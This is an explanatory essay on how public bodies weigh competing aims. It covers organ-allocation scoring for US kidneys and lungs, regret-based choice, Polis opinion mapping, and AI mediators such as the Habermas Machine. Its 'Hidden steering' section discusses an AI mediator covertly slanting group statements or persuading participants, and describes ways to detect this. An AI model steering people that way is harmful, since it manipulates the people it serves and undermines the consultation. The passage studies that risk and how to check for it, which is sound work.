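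People also change their answers when asked the same question again. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked participants in ten sessions over two weeks the same questions about who should receive a kidney. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision hard or took longer over it.

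This affects the weights as well as how much confidence they deserve. Suppose 80 percent of people really prefer the first type of patient, but everyone gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time. Then 74 percent of the answers favour the first type (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the estimated ratio of the weights drops from 4 to about 2.8. An agency could at least measure this error by repeating the questions on another day. However, a changed answer is not always an error, because the person may have thought of something new. One participant in the 2022 kidney exercise wrote "this one is so hard" about a comparison between two patients.

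### The kidney redesign of 2004 to 2014

KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026) reports that about 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant, most of them for a kidney. It also reports that surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) decides the order in which patients receive organ offers. Federal rules require it to seek the best use of donated organs, allocate them equitably, and ignore where a patient lives except when distance affects another aim, such as avoiding waste. The rules do not specify how to weigh these aims against each other.

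David Robinson describes one attempt in *Voices in the Code* (2022). In the early 2000s, the network allocated most kidneys largely by waiting time, so a kidney that could have worked for decades might go to a patient with a few years to live, while a young patient received one that soon failed. In 2004 the network's kidney committee began to redesign the system.

The committee at first favoured a score called life years from transplant, which estimated how much longer a patient would live with a new kidney than on dialysis. In an invented example, a 30-year-old who would live 35 years with a transplant and 15 without gains 20 years, while a 65-year-old who would live 12 years with one and 6 without gains 6. Ranking patients this way would get more years of life from the same kidneys, but older patients would wait much longer for a kidney, and many would die before getting one. The committee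 dropped the score after patients and doctors objected at a public forum in Dallas in 2007 and afterwards. Some thought it unfair to older people, and others thought the predictions too complicated and too inaccurate to decide who gets a kidney.

In 2011 the committee proposed matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials warned that this probably broke the law against age discrimination, so it dropped that proposal too.

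The policy that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The 20% of kidneys expected to last longest go first to the 20% of adults expected to survive longest, and waiting time still matters a great deal for the rest. The network now counts waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of the day a patient joins the list, which helps people whose doctors referred them late. Dialysis Patient Citizens, a patients' group, welcomed this change. Patients whose antibodies would attack almost any donated kidney also gained. The most sensitised receive 202.1 points, and a year of waiting is worth 1 point, so no other patient could catch up by waiting.

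Robinson credits the network with publishing simulations of each proposal, so that people could see who would gain and lose before anything changed. This probably explains why the objections came early enough to make a difference. The process took ten years, and professionals participated much more than patients did.

### The 2022 kidney exercise

The 2014 system still sorts patients into classes with hard boundaries. A patient just outside a circle around the donor's hospital can rank below everyone inside it, no matter how long she has waited. In 2018 the network decided to replace such classes for every organ with a single score that adds up points for each criterion, an approach it calls continuous distribution.

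From 27 January to 23 March 2022, the committee opened its AHP exercise for kidneys to anyone, and 431 people took part. The exercise had 8 criteria, which make 28 possible pairs. Of the participants, 65 percent were professionals at transplant hospitals, 10 percent were patients (including recipients' relatives) and about 1 percent were members of the general public. They ranked medical urgency (when a patient can no longer have dialysis) first and closeness to the donor hospital last.

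Larkin warned the committee that the overall result leaned towards the views of transplant hospitals and was not a public opinion survey. The report therefore also included a version in which each of six groups counted equally. But that version gave each member of the public roughly 70 times as much influence as each hospital professional, because about 4 members of the public took part, compared with about 280 professionals. Neither version shows what Americans would choose, and a random sample would have been better for that.

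The comments gave reasons and suggestions that the ratings could not capture. One participant thought that a person who had previously donated a kidney should always get priority because he had given up his spare. Another opposed using medical urgency at all because hospitals could easily game it. Several suggested removing that criterion from the score and handling the rare patients without dialysis access through an exceptions process.

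### Lungs and the efficient frontier

The lung committee was the first to adopt continuous distribution, and analysts from MIT helped it choose the weights. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the work. The team included Dimitris Bertsimas, who had worked on Boston's school start times.

Committees had usually picked a few sets of weights, simulated them, and tried again if the results looked bad. Under the MIT team's approach, the committee would first discuss outcomes, such as deaths and travel distance, and software would then find the weights that came closest to producing them. People generally find it easier to say how many extra deaths they would accept than whether a weight should be 10 or 15 percent.

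The difficulty was that each simulation took a long time. The simulator replayed the waiting list and the donors of 2009 to 2011 under a new set of rules, and the software needed to compare a very large number of them. The team's solution, which they illustrate with a simplified problem, has four steps:

1. Draw many sets of six weights at random, each adding up to 1, and simulate them all.
2. For each outcome, fit a formula that predicts the simulated result from the weights. For deaths it is β₁w₁ + … + β₆w₆ + γ, where the analyst estimates each β and γ from the simulations.
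3. Find the weights with the fewest predicted deaths that also meet certain limits. The median lung may travel no further than before (167 nautical miles), and the gaps in transplant rates by age, sex, height and blood type may not grow.
4. Change one limit, such as the distance, and solve the problem again.

Because the formulas in step 2 are simple sums, a computer can solve step 3 almost at once. Repeating step 4 traces out the efficient frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one goal without loss on another. Suppose policy P leads to 400 deaths and a median distance of 200 miles, Q to 380 deaths and 250 miles, and R to 390 deaths and 260 miles. Q is better than R on both goals, so R is not on the frontier and can be rejected without debate. Choosing between P and Q means deciding whether preventing 20 deaths justifies adding 50 miles to the median distance.

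The existing lung policy was like R. At the same median distance, the best new policies had over 100 fewer simulated deaths a year on the waiting list. The frontier also bent where placement efficiency, the criterion that favours nearby patients, had a weight of about 10 percent, and the committee chose 10 percent. At lower weights, lungs travelled further but few additional patients survived, while at higher weights deaths rose quickly.

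Choosing the bend is a sensible decision but not a purely technical one. A committee that thought flights were very costly, or that long flights led hospitals to refuse lungs, could reasonably have chosen a higher weight.

To choose a weight for blood type, the team generated 10,000 random policies. More weight on blood type raised the transplant rate for people with type O, who can receive organs only from type O donors, and lowered it for everyone else. A large weight widened the gaps between blood types, so the committee kept the weight at 5 percent.

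Papalexopoulos and colleagues also say that the method turned a potentially contentious discussion into a civil one based on evidence. They are describing their own project, but the contrast with Boston is plausible. The lung committee saw the trade-off as a curve and could still choose a point on it, whereas Boston's families first saw it as a finished timetable.

### What happened after March 2023

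The new lung policy took effect on 9 March 2023. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, an account by analysts who helped design the policy, reports a projected reduction of about 20 percent in waiting-list mortality.

The observed results are encouraging but less precise. ConsultantLive reported that a study presented at a 2025 conference found significantly better outcomes on the waiting list, especially for the sickest patients. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that access appears to have improved for women, short patients and some sensitised patients. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's own two-year report found similar short-term survival after transplants before and after the change. Survival had been a concern because a policy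 that favours the sickest could have led to more failed transplants.

None of this confirms the 20 percent forecast. Mortality on the waiting list had been falling for a decade and donations had been rising, so a comparison of the years before and after March 2023 would probably have shown some improvement anyway. The simulator was also a weak basis for a precise forecast. Shin and colleagues call it outdated and note that outsiders could not see or change how it worked. It used data on patients from 2009 to 2011, before the network replaced local donor areas with wider circles in 2017.

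Soon after the launch, an analysis by the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation found that the new score put type O patients at a disadvantage, and the network changed the scoring to correct it. The designers had studied blood type closely and had required that the gaps between groups not grow, so the error shows how far a simulated result can be from a real one. The correction reduced the problem, but the review still lists type O patients among those with worse access.

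Lungs also travelled further, and more of them went to patients out of sequence. This means that the organisation recovering an organ skips people on the ranked list, often because it fears the organ will spoil before someone accepts it. When organisations do this often, the weights matter less, because the score no longer determines who gets the organ.

### The emergency change to the lung score

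In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, linked the rise in out-of-sequence allocation to the new lung policy. The network's board asked the lung committee for a proposal by 20 November. The committee first recommended more simulation, a strategy for all organs, and a short trial of extra points for nearby patients, according to the summary of a 13 November meeting (OPTN, 2025).

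It then had about a week to model a change to the score. In the model, giving placement efficiency more than 15 percent of the weight raised deaths on the waiting list. At 15 percent, with a new scale for distance, lungs travelled much shorter distances and most of the harm to children and type O patients disappeared. Short patients, who need small lungs and already had the lowest transplant rates, could still be slightly worse off, according to another OPTN summary (2025).

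On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 to make the change as an emergency action. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after the change.

| Part of the score | From March 2023 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
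| Under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Previously donated an organ | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

A change of five points can reorder patients. Suppose patient X has 45 points for medical and other reasons and 2 of the 10 points for placement, while patient Y, who is nearer, has 41 and 5. X leads 47 to 46. If both keep the same share of the available placement points, the new weights give X 45.5 and Y 46.2, so Y gets the lungs.

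The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), with the support of 17 other patient groups, complained that the board had overridden the committee's unanimous opposition and not consulted patients. The minutes in OPTN (2025) show that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that point, but that it voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that this was the most responsible version if the board insisted on acting. The complaint about consultation is stronger, because the board allowed itself up to six months after the change took effect to ask for public comments.

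The board accepted a likely harm to some patients to reduce a problem that was already shrinking. There is a reasonable case for this, because a slightly worse ranking that organisations follow could be better for patients than one they ignore. But national data presented at the same meeting showed that out-of-sequence allocation had fallen close to its level before the new policy, and OPTN itself says the change will not completely solve the problem.

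The change took effect in May 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation. Patients, relatives and the lung programme at Penn Transplant Institute commented in early July, and the Penn programme strongly opposed the change. A study by Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that giving more weight to distance lowers the ranking of patients who are hard to match, such as those with type O blood, RT Magazine reported. At a board meeting in June, a member asked about a dashboard that would help to evaluate the change by showing out-of-sequence allocation for each organ. Staff were still building it, according to OPTN (2026). The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

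### New goals for the kidney score

Kidney patients have waited longer for their new policy. After the 2022 exercise, the committee worked with MIT on weights that would minimize disruption as kidney allocation moved to a points system. On 5 September 2023, the board added three aims: waste fewer kidneys, allocate fewer out of sequence, and consider a faster route for kidneys that are hard to place. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes what followed.

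The board had good reason to add them. KSAT reported that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. Participants in the AHP exercise ranked a nearby patient last, but they were comparing two patients who could each use the kidney and did not consider the risk that it would go unused. The score therefore omitted the goal of avoiding waste, and the original weights could not show how much people would give up to achieve it.

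The new aims also required a new simulator, because the existing one could not predict whether a hospital would refuse a kidney. Analysts tested nine versions and found one that reproduced past patterns fairly well, though it slightly underestimated waste. None of the nine could reliably predict how long kidneys would spend on ice, which is one of the main reasons hospitals refuse them.

By early 2025 the committee had four optimised sets of weights, each with different compromises on distance and on matching long-lasting kidneys to patients expected to live a long time. None of the sets included the new aims yet.

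| Policy | Limit on median distance, compared with existing policy | Minimum transplants for the top fifth by expected survival | Weight on nearness | Weight on longevity matching | Weight on waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 100% | 100% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| B2 | 110% | 100% | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| C2 | 110% | 97% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| D2 | 125% | 97% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 5.1% |

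In all four, medical urgency has a weight of only 9.6 percent, although participants had ranked it first, and antibody sensitisation has 40 percent. A weight is only the most points a patient can get for a criterion, so the public cannot judge a set of weights without also seeing the scales used to award the points. The low weight for urgency does not by itself show that the committee ignored the exercise. A patient without dialysis access gets all 9.6 points for urgency. Points for waiting time reach the full weight after ten years and keep rising, so under A2 a patient would have to wait about 25 years to match those 9.6 points. Sensitisation has a high weight because only the most extreme cases receive most of its points.

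The committee also returned to the question that had led to the life-years score being abandoned. It considered matching kidneys to patients by expected longevity across the whole range, instead of only matching the top fifth of kidneys to the top fifth of patients. Simulations showed fewer transplants for patients aged 35 to 50 and more failed kidneys among older patients, and public comments were divided, so the committee kept the 2014 compromise.

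The plan was to finish the whole proposal by the end of 2025, but that November the board was discussing "unpausing" continuous distribution for organs other than lungs, which implies that the work had stopped. In January 2026 it discussed a separate fast route for hard-to-place kidneys. Several hospitals would consider an offer at once, and the kidney would go to the highest-ranked patient among those whose hospitals accepted (OPTN, 2026). As of autumn 2026 there was no sign that the new kidney score had taken effect, more than four years after 431 people helped to set its weights.

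A finished score would determine which patient is offered a kidney, but the surgeon would still decide whether to accept it. KSAT reported that a large study found some hospitals transplant kidney patients about 16 times as quickly as others, partly because some surgeons accept kidneys that others refuse.

### Choosing when people dispute the probabilities

Optimising weights requires a simulator that people trust. For many decisions no such simulator exists, and experts disagree about how likely each future is. In those cases, an agency can look for an option that does tolerably well whichever expert is right.

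One way to do this is to calculate regret, an idea the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between what an option achieves in a given future and what the best option for that future would have achieved. Suppose a city is considering a new scoring system that could turn out well or badly.

| Option | Payoff in good future | Payoff in bad future | Regret in good future | Regret in bad future | Maximum regret |
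|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full roll-out | 10 | −8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pilot | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| No scheme | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The pilot is never more than 4 points worse than the best choice, while each of the others could be 10 points worse. A city that wants to minimise its maximum regret therefore chooses the pilot.

The same table can also narrow a dispute about probabilities. If the good future has probability p, the full roll-out has an expected payoff of 18p − 8 and the pilot has 4p + 2. The roll-out is better only if p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. An expert who says 30 percent and one who says 60 percent should both support the pilot, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement.

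Robust decision making extends this approach to thousands of futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate it under many combinations of assumptions, without estimating how likely each one is. They then look for what the failures have in common, such as high costs together with low take-up, and change the plan to cope with those conditions. Officials compare the revised plans and decide which remaining risks to accept. For the lung score, this could have meant testing each set of weights under different assumptions about how often hospitals refuse distant organs, instead of relying on refusals from 2009 to 2011.

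Adding an option that the city would not choose can change which of the other options minimises maximum regret. Suppose someone adds a faster roll-out to the table, with a payoff of 18 in the good future and −20 in the bad one. Its maximum regret is 22, the highest of any option, so the city would not choose it. But it raises the pilot's regret in the good future from 4 to 12, while the full roll-out's maximum stays at 10, so the full roll-out now has the lowest maximum regret. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. An official who wanted the full roll-out could add a reckless option just to get it, so the city should agree on a list of serious options before it calculates anything.

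A pilot can also be less safe than the table suggests. The transplant network had planned for a small part of the transplant community to test faster ways of placing organs. In August 2024 HRSA told it to delay the tests because hospitals not taking part could face the same problems. When a pilot places a kidney outside the normal sequence, somebody higher on the list, who may never have heard of the pilot, does not get it.

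## AI that summarises and mediates discussion

A few staff members could read every comment from the 431 people who took part in the kidney exercise. A city that asks all its residents how to check welfare applications might receive 20,000 comments, and somebody has to reduce them to a few pages for councillors. Whoever does this decides which remarks make the same point and which to leave out. Software can now do much of this work, either by sorting people's votes on short statements or by using a language model to write statements on the group's behalf.

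### How Polis maps opinions

Polis is a website where people vote on short statements instead of replying to one another. An organiser supplies the first statements. Participants see one statement at a time, choose agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own for others to vote on. In *Polis* (2021), Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain how the software processes the votes.

The software starts with a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It generally leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

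If participants vote on 100 statements, each person's votes form a list of 100 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces each list to two numbers by finding the two combinations of statements on which participants differ most. The two numbers give each person's position on a flat map, where people who voted alike are usually close together.

A method called k-means then sorts the points into groups. It places several centres on the map, assigns each person's point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software tries two to five groups and picks the number that gives tight, well-separated groups.

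Finally, Polis gives each statement a score for group-informed consensus. It estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with the statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to ½ for a group that has not voted yet. Suppose Polis has found a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone has voted on two statements.

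| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| B | 56 | 14 | 70 | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

Statement A has more supporters, but B scores more than twice as high because it has a majority in both groups. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, designed the score so that even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well. This makes sense for finding common ground, but using the score to make decisions would give 20 people something close to a veto over 80.

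### What vTaiwan decided

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteer programmers in Taiwan built at a government minister's request. In 2015 participants used it to discuss Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. They split into camps for and against the company, but large majorities on both sides agreed on some points, such as insurance for passengers. Officials, taxi drivers' representatives and Uber then discussed the results at a public meeting.

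The government's 2016 rules let licensed taxi drivers take bookings through apps and use cars that were not painted yellow. Uber stopped its service in February 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later, working with licensed car-rental firms. Polis had helped show which rules both sides could accept, but officials wrote and enforced them.

vTaiwan also used Polis to discuss Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent, according to Small and colleagues. The government had no legal duty to follow the results. Anyone interested could take part, so the participants were not a representative sample of Taiwan either. Austria avoided this weakness in 2022 by running five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 participants, alongside a national climate assembly. The assembly gave members six weekends to study the subject, and the conversations let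 many other people contribute.

### How the design of Polis affects its results

Organisers and journalists often report the number of groups Polis finds as a fact about the public. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examines 119 conversations with at least 100 voters each and gives reasons for caution. The software always looks for at least two groups, even where no real division exists. It also starts each update of the map from the previous version, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations he could compare. He does not claim that his grouping is more correct than the original.

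The choice of groups can reverse the ranking of statements. Suppose Polis had divided the 100 people in the table differently, into two groups of 50, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between them. With the same votes, statement A would then score 0.62 and statement B 0.48.

Polis also affects which statements people see, because its formula favours those that have attracted agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes, if they are otherwise alike. This saves participants from reading many unpopular suggestions, but it also means that a good idea has few chances to recover if its first votes are unfavourable. In conversations where new statements kept arriving, the typical participant voted on only about 15 percent of those available.

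The organiser also has a large influence. In Gelauff's data, organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements. Participants disagreed in 29 percent of votes on these, but in only 17 percent of votes on participants' own statements. A city that wants to know whether residents object to scoring welfare applicants should therefore include that objection in its opening statements instead of waiting for someone to add it.

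Researchers have proposed changes to the mathematics. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) suggests mapping and clustering methods that would have to represent participants fairly as well as fit the data closely. In *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), Blair, de Raaij and colleagues object to relying on a single division into groups. They would split participants into supporters and opponents of each statement in turn, measure the support for every other statement on both sides, and average the results. In their tests, scores based on this idea were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's score.

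Blair and colleagues also point out that multiplying the groups' levels of support can favour a statement that most of the larger group opposes. For example, a statement might have 60 supporters across groups of 70 and 30 people. If 60 percent of each group supports it, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 30 people from each group support it, the product is higher, at 3/7 × 1, or about 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest level of support in any group, so it ranks the even split higher (0.6 against 0.43). Which rule is better depends on what an organiser means by common ground.

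### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank sentences that somebody has already written. A system from Google DeepMind writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. As an AI mediator, the system takes a group of about five people through six steps, which last around 15 minutes for each question:

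1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings. The participants see the leading candidates and rank them themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
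5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts and ranks new candidates in the light of the critiques, and the participants vote again. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method can find a winner even when majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank three statements as follows.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
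|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the lowest number of winning votes in any of its victories. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B and wins, because its direct victory over B has a strength of 6, while B's only chain to A, through C, has a strength of 5.

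The Schulze method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model writes the candidates. Suppose 60 percent of people want a certain compromise and the model has worded it in three slightly different ways. If everyone voted for one favourite, those supporters might split into three groups of 20 percent, and another statement with 40 percent would win.

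### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Independent raters found them clearer and more informative than the human ones, though no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

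This is a modest advantage over amateurs, since none of the human mediators were professionals. The machine's speed may matter more, because it produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side grew from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no similar change. But groups converged in much the same way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from good mediation rather than from AI.

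Minorities made up 29 percent of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques apparently had an effect. The weights come from software that places each text on a line between the two sides of a question, so they measure which way a statement leans, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons. When participants changed their minds, they moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

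In a further trial, 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but participants heard no expert witnesses and received no other evidence. The trial therefore tested only part of what Ireland's assembly did, and nobody had to act on the results.

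### Generative social choice

A single statement may be the wrong output when a group disagrees. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues proposed a way to produce several statements that together represent the group's opinions proportionally.

Suppose a city wants five statements to represent 100 residents, one for every 20. A language model looks for the statement that a group of 20 residents would all rate as highly as possible. The procedure assigns the statement to those 20 and removes them from the pool. The model then writes a statement for 20 of the remaining 80, and so on. If 80 residents support scoring welfare applicants in some form and 20 firmly reject it, the 20 opponents should get a statement of their own.

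The procedure mathematically guarantees that no group large enough to deserve a statement can find one that would clearly serve all its members better than those assigned to them. Suppose residents would rate any statement from 0 to 10. There cannot be 20 residents who would all rate their assigned statements below 8 but would all rate the same alternative 8 or higher. The same holds for any other cutoff.

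The guarantee assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. No real model does, so organisers still need to ask people whether the statements represent them. When Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans, most felt well represented. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a different social-choice method than by one from Polis.

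### AI in live discussions

People who use the Habermas Machine never talk to one another, but other software supports groups that do. When Stanford's online platform nudges quiet participants, it sometimes suggests an argument the group has hardly discussed. Gelauff and colleagues describe how it can also combine similar questions from many small groups within minutes, so that a panel of experts can answer them. A trial in Nepal, which used only audio and faced harder technical conditions, mostly confirmed the Finnish result that opinions shift by similar amounts with and without a human moderator.

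*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) presents BCause, a tool that turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments for and against each position. People who missed the meeting can then add to the map online. The map shows the reasons for each view, whereas Polis records only votes.

Camden Council in London has worked with the think tank Demos on a trial of digital discussion tools called Waves. Local trials are useful because a council has a real decision to make and must answer to residents for it. Participants in DeepMind's experiments had much less reason to bargain hard or complain about the result.

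### Bland agreement

People agree most easily on statements with little content. Almost any group would endorse "The city should treat welfare applicants fairly", but that doesn't help anybody decide whether to use a model. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), members of the DeepMind team concede that their method might produce short, empty statements in large groups. Their experiments produced informative statements, but only in groups of about five.

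The researchers propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then across each group of ten tables, and finally across the ten groups. Residents could check the statement at each stage. The researchers hope this would ease Fishkin's trilemma by letting far more people deliberate, but they have not tested it.

Working in stages could also hide a minority. If 10 percent of the residents hold a view and are spread evenly, each table of ten has one of them and may reasonably leave that person's view out of its statement. If every table does so, the view disappears before the second stage, although 100 people hold it. Generative social choice with ten statements would aim to give those 100 people a statement of their own. A council can also test any group statement by checking which of the council's options it rules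 out. If it rules out none, the group has not yet given useful advice.

### Less practice at deliberating

Deliberation can have value beyond the text it produces, because people learn to listen and to disagree in person. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the relationships between participants. The Habermas Machine largely removes these relationships, since participants write privately to it and read what it writes back.

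Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that trust and empathy may suffer, and that people who do not trust one another may find it harder to put an agreed policy into practice. But they argue that privacy also lets participants say what they think without worrying how others will see them. A human facilitator could also use the machine's drafts to start a conversation, which seems better where people have to go on living or working together. Any loss of trust and empathy matters less in a citywide opinion survey, because the alternative is usually a questionnaire.

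Video calls do not fully solve the problem either. Gelauff and colleagues, who built Stanford's platform, say they have not managed to reproduce the friendships that form over shared meals and coffee.

### Distorted summaries

A language model that summarises a discussion can omit, exaggerate or invent points. In a group of five, each member can check whether the statement includes their view, but nobody can easily check a summary of 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. In a welfare consultation, these could be the people with the most to say about how the rules work in practice.

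They suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions, asking follow-up questions when the model is uncertain, and using another AI system to look for flaws in the summary. Correction by participants is probably the most reliable of these, because an AI checker may miss the same things as the first model. A city could also have two people read a random sample of 200 comments without seeing the summary, list the main points, and count how many the summary contains. The city should deliberately add some comments from small groups, as a random sample may miss them.

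High approval does not prove that a summary is accurate. People may endorse a well-written paragraph that leaves out their main objection, particularly if they have forgotten exactly what they wrote.

### Hidden steering

A mediator can influence a group by choosing which compromise to propose and how to word it, and language models are now very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were used to persuade people, whereas the Habermas Machine is designed to write statements that people will endorse. The result therefore shows what an AI mediator could do if someone used it to persuade, but it isn't evidence that existing mediators do this.

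DeepMind's researchers tested whether the statements shown to participants in their virtual assembly steered their views. Groups that received more statements leaning towards one side did not move significantly further in that direction. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the estimated effect was in the direction of steering and the test could have missed a small effect. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that an AI assistant that coaches participants one to one and builds rapport with them would carry a greater risk of manipulation.

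Participants would find it hard to notice a slight slant in an AI mediator's statements, since each group sees only its own. Comparing many groups would make the slant easier to find. An organiser could give the same opinions to two models from different companies and see whether their statements lean the same way, or give some groups a human mediator and compare how participants' views change. Publishing the model's instructions would also make deliberate steering harder to hide.

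### Dependence on private companies

A city that uses a commercial model for consultation depends on a company that can change the model, withdraw it or raise its price. The company may also have an interest in the subject, for example if residents are discussing how to regulate AI. DeepMind has published the questions and data from its experiments, and a city could build a similar system with an ordinary chatbot. But Tessler and colleagues found that their specially trained model did better than a newer, larger one that had only received instructions. A city that wanted the same quality would probably need its own training data and specialists.

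Polis is easier for outsiders to examine. Its creators made the code public in 2016 after requests from the Taiwanese government, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023). This allowed Gelauff to discover that from March 2025 to July 2026 an error had switched off the formula for choosing which statements to show, so all statements had the same priority. The error lasted that long even though anyone could read the code, which suggests that public code is only useful if someone has the time and skill to check it.

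Gelauff could not reproduce the original groups either, because the files organisers download do not record each step of the calculation. A city can require a supplier to keep those records, along with the exact version of the model and every draft it produced. Without them, a resident who thinks the summary misrepresents the discussion cannot show where it went wrong.

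## AI agents that speak for people

The Habermas Machine combines opinions quickly, but participants still have to write an opinion, then read and criticise the drafts. Few people would do that for every question their city faces. An AI representative, an agent that argues or votes for a particular person, could do it for them.

People use words like "agent" and "digital twin" for three different things. In Amsterdam, a resident could tell an agent what she thinks about scoring welfare applicants and send it into a discussion. A company could predict her vote from her age, education and past choices, without asking her about scoring. Or the city could have a language model play 1,000 invented residents.

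| | Source of its opinions | Who can correct it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed agent | What a person told it | That person | Ask her whether it represented her |
| Vote predictor | Data about a person | That person, if she sees the prediction | Compare it with her real vote |
| Simulated public | A language model and a set of profiles | No one, because the people don't exist | Compare the totals with a real survey |

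An instructed agent also has to predict whenever the discussion reaches a point its owner never mentioned.

### Augmented democracy

In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a researcher who builds tools for exploring public data, proposed giving each citizen a digital twin that predicts how she would vote on a bill. *Augmented Democracy* explains that the twin would learn from questionnaires, its owner's corrections and, if she agreed, data such as her reading habits. She could choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and change it at any time. The twins' combined votes would show how much support a bill would have had if users had voted on it instead of their elected representatives.

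Hidalgo's main argument is that people have too little time and attention for direct democracy. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million in one round, yet only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. He wanted unofficial experiments with no legal effect, and thought the technology of the time could not produce competent digital twins.

### How well a model predicts a vote

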